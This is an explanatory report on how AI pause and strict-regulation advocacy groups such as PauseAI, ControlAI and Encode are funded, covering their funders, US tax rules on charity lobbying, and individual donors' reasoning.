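# How AI pause campaigns and strict-regulation lobbying groups are funded without the field's largest donor

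## The groups, their demands and the funders around them

Since 2023 a few organisations have campaigned for governments to halt the development of more powerful artificial intelligence, or to pass laws that would let a regulator block a dangerous system. They emerged from or alongside the field of AI safety, whose researchers and policy specialists try to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Most of that field's philanthropic money comes from one American grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Very little of it has reached the campaigners, who have relied on gifts from individuals, some of them wealthy, and on grants from two smaller funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

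In this debate, a *pause* means a halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, usually under an international treaty. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The demand for a pause reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling for one. More than 33,000 people signed it, according to FLI's *2023 Annual Report*. The first group set up to keep campaigning for a pause formed two months later.

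### The groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in May 2023. The group wants a treaty that stops the training of more capable general-purpose models until someone knows how to keep them under control. It holds protests, hands out leaflets, and runs workshops that teach volunteers to lobby their own representatives. Volunteers did the early work. According to its donation page, PauseAI registered a non-profit foundation in February 2024. The foundation, called Stichting PauseAI or PauseAI Global, coordinates the national chapters.

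The Center for AI Policy opened in Washington in June 2023 and closed in 2025, when it ran out of money. It wanted Congress to create a licensing system for frontier models, with evaluations by independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. Its staff drafted a model bill for this and met with congressional staffers more than 400 times in two years.

ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded in Britain in 2023, wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI vastly more powerful than humans. It briefs legislators one by one and supports the briefings with publicity. On its *About Us* page, the group claims credit for draft bills for the UK and the US, press coverage and several viral videos.

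PauseAI US makes the same demand as PauseAI Global but is a separate American charity with its own leadership, budget and strategy. Its founder, Holly Elmore, worked alone as an organiser before she incorporated it. PauseAI US says it builds a grassroots movement and lobbies lawmakers, both by meeting them directly and by mobilising their constituents.

The Midas Project is a watchdog that compares AI companies' safety promises with what they do, publishes the discrepancies and campaigns against the companies involved.

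Stop AI goes further than the PauseAI groups and demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Its members practise civil disobedience and have blocked the entrances of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and accepted arrest.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, the oldest of the seven groups, in 2020 as Encode Justice, a youth campaign against biased algorithms. By 2024 it was co-sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to follow written safety plans and undergo outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. Encode still works mainly through state and federal legislation, backed by organised young people.

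PauseAI Global, PauseAI US and Stop AI want a halt. The Center for AI Policy, ControlAI and Encode are strict-regulation groups, which lobby, or lobbied, for binding law that could block or delay a frontier model. ControlAI is close to the first group because the ban it seeks on superintelligence would halt the most ambitious part of frontier development, but it pursues that ban through statutes and has also taken up narrower causes. In 2024 it joined Encode and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in a campaign to ban deepfakes and hold everyone in the chain that produces them liable (FLI, *2024 Annual Report*, 2026). The Midas Project is in neither group because it targets company conduct.

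The groups' different demands lead to different costs. Volunteers can do most of the work for a protest, but drafting bills and meeting legislators takes salaried specialists. American tax law also limits how much lobbying a tax-deductible gift can fund.

### The three funders

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). The organisation expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It will pay out some of the committed money over several years.

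The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give money in the field, puts Coefficient's 2025 figure at about $400 million. That total is the sum of public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. It counts a different set of grants, and policy grants may account for part of the gap between the figures. Coefficient Giving (2026) reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes, more than double the year before.

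The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises the evaluation of applicants through a procedure it calls the S-Process, and the donor, mainly Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, then pays the grants. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations totalling $34.33 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million SFF had expected to give. Roughly $29 million of that was for AI work, and most of the rest was for biosecurity. About $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. For 2026, SFF estimates $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds, with recommendations due in the autumn.

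SFF is a natural place for these groups to apply because Tallinn wants to support restrictions on AI. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among the restrictions he favors. Coefficient Giving has mostly avoided the campaigners, and funders who turned them down have cited the political risks of advocacy and the weaknesses of particular applicants.

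FLI makes grants and also runs its own campaigns. Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it a large unconditional donation in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page. Its audited *Financial Statements* show total spending of $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to charitable organisations. In 2023 it spent $9.9 million on grantmaking. The accounts do not separate AI from other causes, and FLI has also funded research on the effects of nuclear war, so $26.7 million is an upper limit on what this legal entity granted to charities for AI work in 2025.

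SFF and FLI are small only compared with Coefficient Giving. In the *Bulletin*'s estimates for 2025, SFF ranks third, behind Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy and slightly ahead of the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic ($30 million). Longview, which advises wealthy donors, moved about $60 million. The estimates leave out FLI, but its grants would place it close to Macroscopic.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gives far more than SFF or FLI, and the gap is growing. SFF's recommendations for 2025 equal about a tenth of what Coefficient committed that year, and FLI's grants about a thirteenth. These ratios are rough because Coefficient counts commitments, SFF counts recommendations, and FLI records grants as an expense once it has promised them without conditions. If the forecasts for 2026 hold, Coefficient will commit at least 25 times what SFF distributes. Coefficient reports that its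 staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, which is about as much per year as SFF recommended for all its applicants in 2025.

These "minor" sums are very large for the campaign groups. PauseAI Global says it ran its first three years on less than $600,000. SFF recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025 alone, and FLI spent $5.8 million that year on its own marketing and communications. A grant that SFF or FLI would consider ordinary can therefore decide whether a campaign group survives the following year.

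### Runway and donor concentration

*Runway* is cash in hand divided by monthly spending. A group with $240,000 in the bank that spends $40,000 a month has a runway of six months. If it hires two people and spending rises to $60,000 a month, its runway falls to four months. A promised grant of $120,000 doesn't count toward runway until the money arrives.

Six months of cash may not cover the wait for a grant. SFF closed its 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce its recommendations between September and November, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. A group that applied in April with six months of cash could run out in October before it gets an answer, and payment comes later still. A small group would then have to find a faster source of money or start cutting spending before it knows the result.

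*Donor concentration* is the share of a group's total income that comes from its largest donor. A group that takes in $1 million a year, including $700,000 from one foundation, has a donor concentration of 70%. A group with the same income from ten donors of $100,000 each has a concentration of 10%. Both might have a year's runway, but if each lost its largest donor, the first would have to replace or cut most of its budget, while the second would lose only a tenth of its income.

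A group's cash runway and its reliance on one donor are hard to interpret without knowing who funds it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ended 2025 with $2.9 million in cash, enough for about three weeks at that year's spending of $46.2 million, and its auditors noted that one donor had supplied 99% of its revenue. FLI discloses in the same accounts that $45.2 million of the revenue came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit whose board includes FLI's executive director. FLI also says that it covers shortfalls from funds that function as an endowment, so it may be further from collapse than its cash balance suggests. Presumably the Lightcone Foundation holds much of that endowment, and FLI draws on it as needed.

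A group's funding can also be more concentrated than it looks. A group that gets half its income from SFF and half from FLI has a concentration of 50% on paper, but Tallinn pays for most of SFF's grants and has sat on FLI's board since its founding. FLI says that he is one of five directors, all bound by the same conflict-of-interest policy, and that Buterin has no role in its decisions. That is somewhat reassuring, but Tallinn still has influence at both funders, and a group that fell out with him might find both harder to approach.

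### Where the figures come from

No public body compiles these groups' finances. Tracing their funding requires combining funders' grant lists, tax filings, the groups' own donor pages and their fundraising appeals, each of which can mislead in a different way.

Grant lists are the easiest source to use and the least complete. SFF publishes "most" of its recommendations and warns that some may never become grants. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), an entry in its grant list, gives $200,000 as the "amount recommended" and 12 May 2026 as the publication date, but no payment date. The gaps in Coefficient Giving's list matter most here. The *Bulletin*'s compiler counted 226 public grants for 2025 but could not establish how much Coefficient had given to AI safety in unpublished grants. A group's absence from a public list is therefore weak evidence that it received nothing. The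 evidence is fairly good if the group also says it received nothing, because a group that is short of money has little reason to hide a large supporter from other donors unless that supporter asked for secrecy.

Tax filings give better totals but come out later. An American nonprofit with an extension can file its return for a calendar year as late as the following November, so in October 2026 some returns for 2025 may still be missing. The public copy normally leaves out donors' names. When a project has no charity of its own, an established charity often receives the money for it, and the grant is listed under that charity's name. In the UK, small companies, including non-profit ones like ControlAI's UK company, can file a balance sheet without publishing their income and spending. PauseAI has held ANBI status, the Dutch tax status for charities, since February 2024, so Dutch law requires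 it to publish summary accounts online.

Donor pages can name donors that tax filings omit. PauseAI Global publishes a list of its donors and how much each gave, which few nonprofits do. But the group compiles the list itself, and some donors insist on anonymity, including AI company employees who fear retaliation from their employers. Such pages also become outdated. PauseAI's donation page still lists a little over 1,000 members and protests in seven countries, though the organisation has since grown beyond those figures.

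Fundraising appeals hold the most detail, but a group writing one has to show that it is both effective and short of money. It will therefore tend to dwell on meetings and press coverage and say little about failed hires or money that is likely to arrive soon. In its appeal for core funding, PauseAI UK reports about three months of runway "at our minimal expenditure". At ordinary spending the cash would run out sooner, and the figure was out of date as soon as the next donation arrived. Still, an appeal is often the only public document in which a small group gives its current cash position. Statements about bank balances and budgets deserve more trust than statements about influence, because a large donor can ask to see the books before giving, but hardly anyone can check whether a meeting changed a legislator's mind.

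## Tax status and limits on lobbying money

A group's legal form determines which donors can give to it and how much of their money it may spend on lobbying. American law matters most because the largest funders and most of the companies the campaigners want to restrain are American.

### Charities and social welfare organisations

Most American nonprofits in this debate fall under one of two subsections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity in the everyday sense, and a 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation, the usual form for a group that mainly lobbies. PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3), and ControlAI's American arm is a 501(c)(4).

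Gifts to a charity are deductible, so the government in effect pays part of them. For a donor who itemises deductions and pays a 35% tax rate, a $10,000 gift to a charity costs roughly $6,500, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $10,000. The IRS, the American tax authority, explains in *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* that gifts to these groups may sometimes be deductible as a business expense, but this will rarely apply to someone who gives out of fear of extinction. The group may also have to tell donors that their gifts are not deductible.

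In return for the deduction, a charity accepts limits on its political activity. It may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025). A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, and may also campaign in elections as long as that is not its primary activity. ControlAI's American arm could therefore endorse a candidate for Congress, whereas PauseAI US would put its tax exemption at risk by doing so.

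### Which donors can give to each

An individual can write a cheque to either kind of group. Institutions have less freedom.

A private foundation, usually a charity that one family or company finances, pays a tax on any money it spends to influence legislation, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012). It can still support a charity that does some lobbying if it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. It can also pay for a 501(c)(4)'s educational work, but it must supervise how the group spends the money.

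A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying money in and later recommends where it should go. The U.S. Code (2023) taxes a payment from such an account to a non-charity unless the payment has a charitable purpose and the sponsor exercises "expenditure responsibility", which roughly means checking the recipient beforehand and collecting reports afterwards. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023), the tax is 20% of the payment, and a manager who knowingly approved it owes another 5%. So a sponsor can lawfully pay a 501(c)(4) for some kinds of work, but it has little reason to take on the paperwork and risk for one donor.

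TaxProf Blog's *The DAF Boom, in Political Context* quotes research by Brian Mittendorf and Helen Flannery, who found that nearly 6% of payments from donor-advised funds went to charities that lobby or have politically active affiliates, compared with 3.6% of payments from other sources.

Employers that match their staff's donations set their own rules, and many exclude 501(c)(4) groups. In a discussion below the essay *Stop donating to AI safety research*, its author argues that advocacy charities such as PauseAI can receive money from foundations, donor-advised funds and matching programmes, while 501(c)(4) lobbying groups largely can't. The author says they do not know whether the charities receive much from these sources.

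### The estimate that 38% of giving is out of reach

Tristan Williams, a former researcher at the Center for AI Policy, wrote in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025) that restrictions on foundations, donor-advised funds and matching programmes make about 38% of American giving unavailable to 501(c)(4) groups.

The number comes from a footnote in which Williams adds up three shares of total giving. Foundations supply 19%. Donor-advised funds make up about 18%, which is their 27% share of individual giving multiplied by individuals' 66% share of all giving. Corporate matching adds about 0.5%, or $2.86 billion of $592 billion. Williams calls the result "very" rough.

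Most of the inputs match other sources. Business Madison's *Report finds charitable donations up in 2024* (2025) gives the same shares for individuals and foundations, and Candid (2026), which collects data on nonprofits, again puts foundations at 19% for 2025. The exception is the 27%, which dates from 2022. The 2024 figure was 22.8%, according to the annual report on donor-advised funds that TaxProf Blog quotes, and using it lowers the total to between 34% and 35%. Counting the $64.89 billion that the funds paid out in 2024, instead of the $89.64 billion that donors paid in, lowers the total to about 30%. Payouts seem the better measure, since money that stays in an account doesn't reach any group.

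"Closed off" is also too strong. Williams says in another footnote that he had not confirmed the restriction, and that someone familiar with the funding world thought such gifts were at least more complicated. The rules on donor-advised funds support that person's view.

The 38% figure is also hard to apply to AI campaigns because it leaves out gifts to 501(c)(4) groups. Giving USA, which produces the standard annual estimates, explains in *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) that its totals cover only gifts to 501(c)(3) organisations, such as churches, universities and hospitals. AI safety depends on a handful of funders, whose own policies matter far more than a national average. Williams, quoted in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, reports that the largest of these funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made large grants for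 both the 501(c)(3) and the 501(c)(4) work of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group. So tax law cannot be the whole reason that Coefficient has mostly avoided the groups in this debate.

### How much a charity may spend on lobbying

By default, a charity must not make lobbying a "substantial part" of what it does. The Florida Nonprofit Alliance points out in *Measuring Lobbying Activities* that the law never defined "substantial". Since 1976, most charities have been able to choose a numerical limit instead by filing a one-page form. This choice, called the 501(h) election after the subsection that allows it, stays in force until the charity revokes it.

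The limit is a sliding percentage of the charity's annual spending. The official figures come from the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*:

| Annual spending | Lobbying allowance |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount above $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount above $1.5 million |
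| Over $17 million | $1 million |

Grassroots lobbying, which means appeals to the public to press for or against legislation, may take up no more than 25% of the lobbying allowance (Political Law Briefing, 2026).

Take a charity that spends $600,000 a year. Its allowance is 20% of the first $500,000, which is $100,000, plus 15% of the remaining $100,000, which is $15,000. It can spend $115,000 on lobbying, or 19% of its budget, and at most $28,750 of that on appeals to the public. It could put the whole $115,000 into direct lobbying of legislators. The Treasury regulation, in the text that FindLaw publishes, includes an example with the same budget and the same result. (The spending in question is "exempt purpose expenditures". The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits, in *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*, defines these as all payments except investment management, unrelated businesses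 and certain fundraising costs, so the charity's full budget might be a little over $600,000.)

That amount might pay for one experienced lobbyist in Washington, with travel and a share of the rent. The percentage a charity can spend on lobbying falls as its budget rises, so it would need a budget of $3 million to spend $300,000 on lobbying.

A charity that goes over its limit pays a tax of 25% on the excess. If the $600,000 charity spent $135,000 on lobbying, it would owe $5,000, which a determined group might accept. Repeated overspending is riskier, because a charity loses its exemption if its lobbying over four years exceeds 150% of its combined allowances. The same test applies separately to its grassroots lobbying. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity spends $470,000 on lobbying over four years, within its allowance of $580,000. It still loses its exemption for the following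 year, because it spent $220,000 of that on grassroots lobbying and the ceiling was $217,500. The grassroots test is a greater risk for groups that mobilise constituents than for groups that brief legislators in private.

### What counts as lobbying

The legal definitions of lobbying are narrower than ordinary usage, so these limits restrict a protest movement much less than they would if every political act counted. The eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, sets out the definitions for charities that have made the 501(h) election.

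*Direct lobbying* is communication with a legislator, a legislator's staff or an official who helps shape legislation. It must refer to specific legislation and take a view on it. *Grassroots lobbying* is communication with the public that meets the same two conditions and also encourages people to act. Telling readers to contact their representative counts as encouragement, as does printing a legislator's phone number, supplying a petition or naming undecided legislators.

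"Specific legislation" includes a bill that a legislature is considering and a concrete proposal that nobody has introduced yet, but not a general aim. In the regulation's example, a pamphlet with a coupon for readers to send to their legislators that says "I support a drug-free America" is not lobbying, because the slogan does not refer to a particular proposal. A pamphlet urging readers to tell their senators to vote for the "President's plan for a drug-free America" is lobbying, because people widely use that phrase for a particular proposal.

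By the same reasoning, a protest outside an AI company's office with placards calling for a pause would normally not count as lobbying. If "the AI pause" became the popular name of a bill, a leaflet asking people to ring Congress in support of it would count.

The rule on treaties helps the pause groups even more. A treaty counts as legislation only once the President's representative begins to negotiate it with the other prospective parties. Until then, a charity can call for an international treaty to halt AI development, and urge the public to demand one, without using any of its lobbying allowance. If a president opened negotiations, a leaflet asking readers to write to their senators about the treaty would begin to count against the allowance. Asking Congress to pass a resolution in favour of a treaty already counts, because the definition of legislation covers resolutions.

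The same rules apply to strict-regulation campaigns, such as the one for SB 1047, the California bill that Encode co-sponsored. A charity that emailed Californians asking them to call their state senators in support of the bill would have been doing grassroots lobbying. If one of its employees had asked a senator to vote for the bill, that would have been direct lobbying. A newsletter article praising the bill would have been neither, as long as it didn't name undecided senators or encourage readers to act.

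Several finer rules matter to groups with little money:

- Lobbying by unpaid volunteers does not count, so a volunteer movement can lobby far more than its allowance would buy in salaries. But if a charity trains volunteers to collect signatures for a particular bill, the costs of recruiting them, training them and printing the petitions are grassroots spending.
- A research report may support a bill without counting as lobbying if it sets out the facts fully and fairly and does not tell readers to contact legislators. If the charity later mails the report out with such an appeal, the cost of producing it in the previous six months may count, unless the charity also distributed it widely without the appeal.
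- Technical advice does not count if a legislative body or committee asked for it in writing. A request from a single member's office does not seem to be enough.
- A paid advertisement in the two weeks before a vote on a well-known bill may count even without a call to action. The rule covers television, radio, billboards and general newspapers and magazines. It does not list online video or social media, where small campaigns tend to advertise.

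A 501(c)(4) can plan a campaign without considering the lobbying limits on charities. Strict-regulation groups benefit most from this because they constantly have to discuss particular bills with legislators. A group that wants a treaty can do much more of its work as a charity.

### Fiscal sponsors and paired organisations

A new group waiting for its own charitable status can use a *fiscal sponsor*, a registered charity that receives tax-deductible gifts on the group's behalf, passes the money on and usually keeps a fee. PauseAI US raised money this way through Manifund, an online funding platform, until it obtained its own 501(c)(3) status. The gifts legally belong to the sponsor, so any lobbying they fund generally counts against the sponsor's limit, and a sponsor with several political projects may have to ration lobbying among them.

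A larger organisation can set up both a charity for research and public education and a 501(c)(4) for most of the lobbying. Foundations and donor-advised funds can then support the charity, and the 501(c)(4) needs to raise only the money it spends on lobbying. If the $600,000 charity had a partner that raised another $200,000 in non-deductible gifts, the two could spend $315,000 on lobbying. The charity cannot freely pass deductible donations to its partner because, as Williams warns, a charity that gives too much to such lobbying risks its own status.

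Running a charity alongside a lobbying group requires two sets of accounts and enough staff to keep the work separate, which is hard for a group with five employees. But a lobbying group without a charity loses donors who insist on a tax deduction. The Center for AI Policy was in this position, and it closed before its planned charity could help.

### The Dutch and British forms

PauseAI Global holds ANBI status, the Dutch charitable status. To qualify, an organisation must serve the public interest and not seek profit, according to PauseAI's *Legal information*. The requirements listed there include no numerical cap on lobbying, and PauseAI's policy plan names protests among its activities. Dutch donors can deduct their gifts, and the foundation pays no tax on them. Americans who give directly to the foundation normally get no US tax deduction. The foundation's first financial year ran from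 February 2024 to the end of 2025, so it did not plan to publish an annual report until 2026.

In Britain, ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee, which means it has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small fixed sum if it fails. This form suits nonprofits but does not make them charities. Unless ControlAI also registers as a charity, its donors cannot use Gift Aid, the scheme through which the government adds to charitable gifts. Without registration, it also avoids the rule that a charity may not exist for a political purpose, which includes changing the law. ControlAI's main aim is a statute against superintelligence, so that freedom is probably worth more to it than the tax relief.

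These national differences are one reason the PauseAI groups keep separate accounts. PauseAI US cites in particular its lobbying, which has to follow American law closely. A donor who wants to support "PauseAI" therefore has to choose between organisations, and the choice affects the tax relief on the gift and what the money can pay for.

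## Money from individual donors

New groups tend to start with individuals' money because an individual can decide to support a campaign group in an afternoon, without an application round or a board, and may not care whether the gift is tax-deductible. A *small donor* has given a group less than $10,000 in total, and a *large individual donor* has given $10,000 or more. Both often pay through the same websites, so a large total on a fundraising page may come almost entirely from one person.

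PauseAI US shows this better than any other group, because its founder, Holly Elmore, has asked for money in public at almost every stage.

### One organiser's first donors

Elmore made her first appeal, for her own work, on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. She asked for $10,000 so that she could spend more time organising public support for a pause and pay for events, travel and supplies. The page, *Organizing to pause the development of AI*, lists 33 donors and $7,356 raised, an average of about $223 each.

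Donating through GoFundMe takes about a minute with a bank card. The site keeps 2.9% of each American donation plus 30 cents, so the fees on Elmore's total would roughly equal one average gift. The bigger drawback is that a gift to a private person isn't tax-deductible.

A sum of $7,356 would not cover living costs in Berkeley for long. Elmore wrote in 2024 that she could leave her job because of gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from people connected with Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. These donors did not need a tax deduction. She also received a grant as an individual from Lightspeed Grants, a programme that promised quick decisions.

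Though small, this early money mattered because Elmore needed something to live on while she looked for a fiscal sponsor and learned to write grant applications. She needed a sponsor because foundations generally want to give to a charity, and she estimated that setting one up could take more than a year and a half. She argued that "the rich get richer" in grant-seeking because applicants get better at it with practice and a track record.

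The new organisation then received speculation grants, which SFF makes before its main round, but it appears to have received nothing from the main round in 2024. That left it little time to find another source of funding.

### The Manifund appeal of 2024

In November 2024 PauseAI US announced that its money would last only until the end of the year. It asked for $150,000 to keep operating until the middle of 2025 and posted the appeal on Manifund, then its fiscal sponsor. A group using Manifund describes its project and budget, donors contribute, and anyone can question the group in the comments. A Manifund staff member must approve the project before the group receives the money.

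The appeal's budget included $260,000 a year for three people's salaries, $7,500 to $15,000 for events, and about $24,000 for bookkeeping, insurance, software and other running costs. The total is $291,500 to $299,000 a year, so $150,000 would cover almost exactly six months.

The appeal raised $100,000. The group called this "more than a third of 2025 in runway", which implies an annual budget of just under $300,000 and is consistent with its listed costs. At about $25,000 a month, the money would last four months, until the end of April 2025. The appeal saved the group from closing at New Year but didn't reach its target.

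PauseAI US's account on Manifund lists 12 gifts. One was for $90,000, one was for $5,000, and the other ten totaled $5,000. The median gift was $450. Without the $90,000 gift, the other donations would have kept the group open for about twelve days.

The list doesn't name the donors, but the $90,000 almost certainly came from Greg Colbourn, who runs the EA Hotel, a residence that has lately focused on housing people who work on AI safety. He wrote below the appeal that he had given one Bitcoin, which traded at around $90,000 in the middle of that month. Manifund's Austin Chen helped him transfer the coin without selling it. Colbourn put the benefit at about 32%, because he avoided British capital gains tax. That figure is consistent with his having paid almost nothing for the coin, because a sale taxed at 24% would have left him $68,400 to give, and $90,000 is 32% more. For a large gift of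 this kind, a platform's help with the transfer can be worth far more than its fee.

According to Chen, Manifund charged its 5% fee on everything PauseAI US received because it was the group's legal sponsor, while most other projects on the site paid nothing. On $100,000, the fee would be $5,000, as much as the ten smallest gifts combined. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who also gives out money through Manifund, commented that a fee on small donations would probably raise little and discourage many. PauseAI US may not have paid the fee out of this money. Its withdrawals add up to the full $100,000, and Grantable, a site that compiles American tax filings, lists a grant of the same amount from Manifund's legal entity in 2024. Manifund may have billed the fee separately or waived it.

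Soon afterwards PauseAI US obtained its own charitable status and closed the project, saying it would save on fees by raising money elsewhere. It has since broken with Manifund altogether, saying in a notice on its account that it did so because Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

### Why donors gave, and what sceptics answered

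Colbourn wrote in the comments that he gave because he thought humanity would survive the next five to ten years only if campaigns like this one won a global moratorium. He believed AI safety research had made too little progress, even in theory, to be ready in time. "There's no point being rich when the world ends," he wrote, and he urged other people worth a million or more to give similar amounts. He also said he intended to give about as much to PauseAI Global.

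Someone who shares Colbourn's forecast has good reason to spend their savings soon. But to judge whether a protest group is the best use of the money, they also need some way to compare it with the alternatives.

In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Michael Dickens (2024) reviewed 28 organisations, most of them working on AI policy, spending an hour or two on each. He planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US and $5,000 to a small charity that tests messages about AI risk, and had already given $5,000 to PauseAI Global. He first compared policy work with technical research. His median guess was that making advanced AI safe would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion, so one more dollar for research would rarely decide the outcome. In a rough model that allowed for wide uncertainty in both numbers, he found policy work about three times as valuable per dollar as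 research.

Dickens called his inputs made up, and the result depends heavily on them. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000. It fell below one when he assumed roughly even odds that researchers would succeed without help from governments. The model is more useful for showing what a donor has to believe than for its estimate of three.

Among policy groups, he preferred those that large funders avoid. His rule was not to give to any group that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had funded, because he thought the funder had poor judgement on AI policy and favoured groups that play down extinction. Protests were especially unpopular with institutions, so he expected an individual's money to have more effect there. He chose the American group over PauseAI Global because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States.

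A voter in the *Donation Election Discussion Thread* argued that if a charity already has a large funder, a private gift may only allow that funder to give less. The voter said donations to PauseAI avoid this problem because Open Philanthropy wasn't going to fund it anyway.

Both arguments depend on why the funders stay away. If they are too worried about their reputations, other donors get good value from funding protests, but if they have correctly judged that protests will backfire, another $30,000 does more harm. Dickens had been sceptical of protests. The evidence he read was somewhat stronger than he expected, but it came from sociology, whose findings he doesn't much trust.

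The most substantial reply came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried about losing goodwill inside the AI companies. He imagined OpenAI's executives deciding whether to put 10% or 20% of their most advanced AI systems to work on safety research. Their decision might depend on whether they see safety as something that people they admire care about or as a political enemy's cause. He thought a campaign that won several laws but pushed executives towards seeing safety as an enemy's cause could leave the world worse off. Alexander still leaned towards supporting whatever activism achieved the most for the least lost goodwill, and he was most hopeful about preparing for a pause campaign later, when the danger would be more obvious.

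Dickens answered that the comment had made him less certain. He also thought Alexander was assuming a great deal: that the safety problem is fairly easy, that AI progress will be gradual near the end, and that the executives are open to persuasion. Although he was about to give away $30,000, Dickens conceded that he didn't expect pause protests to work and was only trying to pick the least bad plan.

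The head of the message-testing charity, who stood to receive $5,000 from Dickens, urged him not to fund PauseAI US. He objected to its February 2024 protest against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". He said that OpenAI was only helping with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans, and that some protesters felt deceived when they found out. Dickens agreed that the slogan was misleading but didn't think Elmore had intended to deceive anyone. He thought that she and her critic had both handled their argument badly. The episode slightly lowered his opinion of the group but didn't change his ranking.

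Dickens later confirmed that he had given to both PauseAI groups. If he gave the $30,000 he planned, it can't have gone through the Manifund appeal, where the second-largest gift was $5,000, so PauseAI US must have raised more from individuals that winter than its public total suggests.

### The Donation Election

The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Near the end of the year, its users can pay into a common fund and vote on which charities receive it. In 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the site, matched the first $5,000. According to the EA Forum's *Donation Election* (2024), candidates had to be American 501(c)(3)s or registered British charities and publish a post about how they would use more money. The first requirement excluded 501(c)(4) groups such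 as the Center for AI Policy.

PauseAI US stood in 2024 and won nothing. Toby Tremlett's *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024) gives the votes of the 485 people who took part:

| Charity | Voters who ranked it | First choices | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 249 | 32 | $9,484 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 251 | 60 | $8,271 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 260 | 36 | $7,844 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 187 | 44 | none |
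| PauseAI US | 166 | 43 | none |

More people ranked PauseAI US first than Rethink Priorities (Elmore's former employer) or the Shrimp Welfare Project, both of which won prizes. The count worked by eliminating the weakest candidate and passing each of its votes to the voter's next choice, so a charity also needed to be many people's second or third choice, and PauseAI US was not. Of the 44 voters who ranked every candidate, ten put it last, twice as many as for any other charity. A commenter said this was mostly noise but might also mean that a fair number of people thought the group did harm. Voters who rank every candidate are unusual, so their rankings are weak evidence of what other voters thought.

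Winning would hardly have changed the group's finances, since the smallest prize equalled about ten days of its planned spending for 2025. The publicity may have helped more. One Manifund donor, Jason, increased his gift because the group did well early in the vote, which he took as a sign of broad support in addition to the large sums from Colbourn and Dickens.

During the campaign, Elmore asked voters to prefer her group to the Animal Welfare Fund, which was ahead at the time. She argued that the fund would survive regardless of the vote, while a small political group with few sources of money might not. Her point about survival is fair, but the fund, which gave out $3.7 million that year, says it turns down good projects for lack of money. It could have used the extra money too, so voters still had to judge which group's work did more good.

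A year later, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore (2025) was lukewarm about the election. She had spent a lot of time answering demanding questions. Some donors who read the discussion gave separately, enough to make the effort financially worthwhile, but she suspected they might have given anyway. She didn't stand in 2025 because her father was dying and she hadn't considered the election important enough to make time for. *Donation Election 2025 winners* (2025) lists prizes totaling about $15,200, down from $25,600 the year before, with only 44 people contributing.

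### Donation platforms and regular gifts

PauseAI US could use ordinary donation platforms once it had its own charitable status. It takes donations through Zeffy, which is free for charities and asks donors for an optional tip, and through Every.org, where charities can also raise money for specific purchases.

In one such appeal, PauseAI US sought money for Muster, a system that would find a volunteer's representative, place the call and log it automatically. Volunteers had to follow several steps to make a call, and some gave up partway. The group recorded calls on a Google form, so it missed any that nobody reported. The cheapest Muster contract cost $10,000 for two years. Nine supporters had given $6,375, an average of about $708, so the group needed another $3,625 before it could buy the contract.

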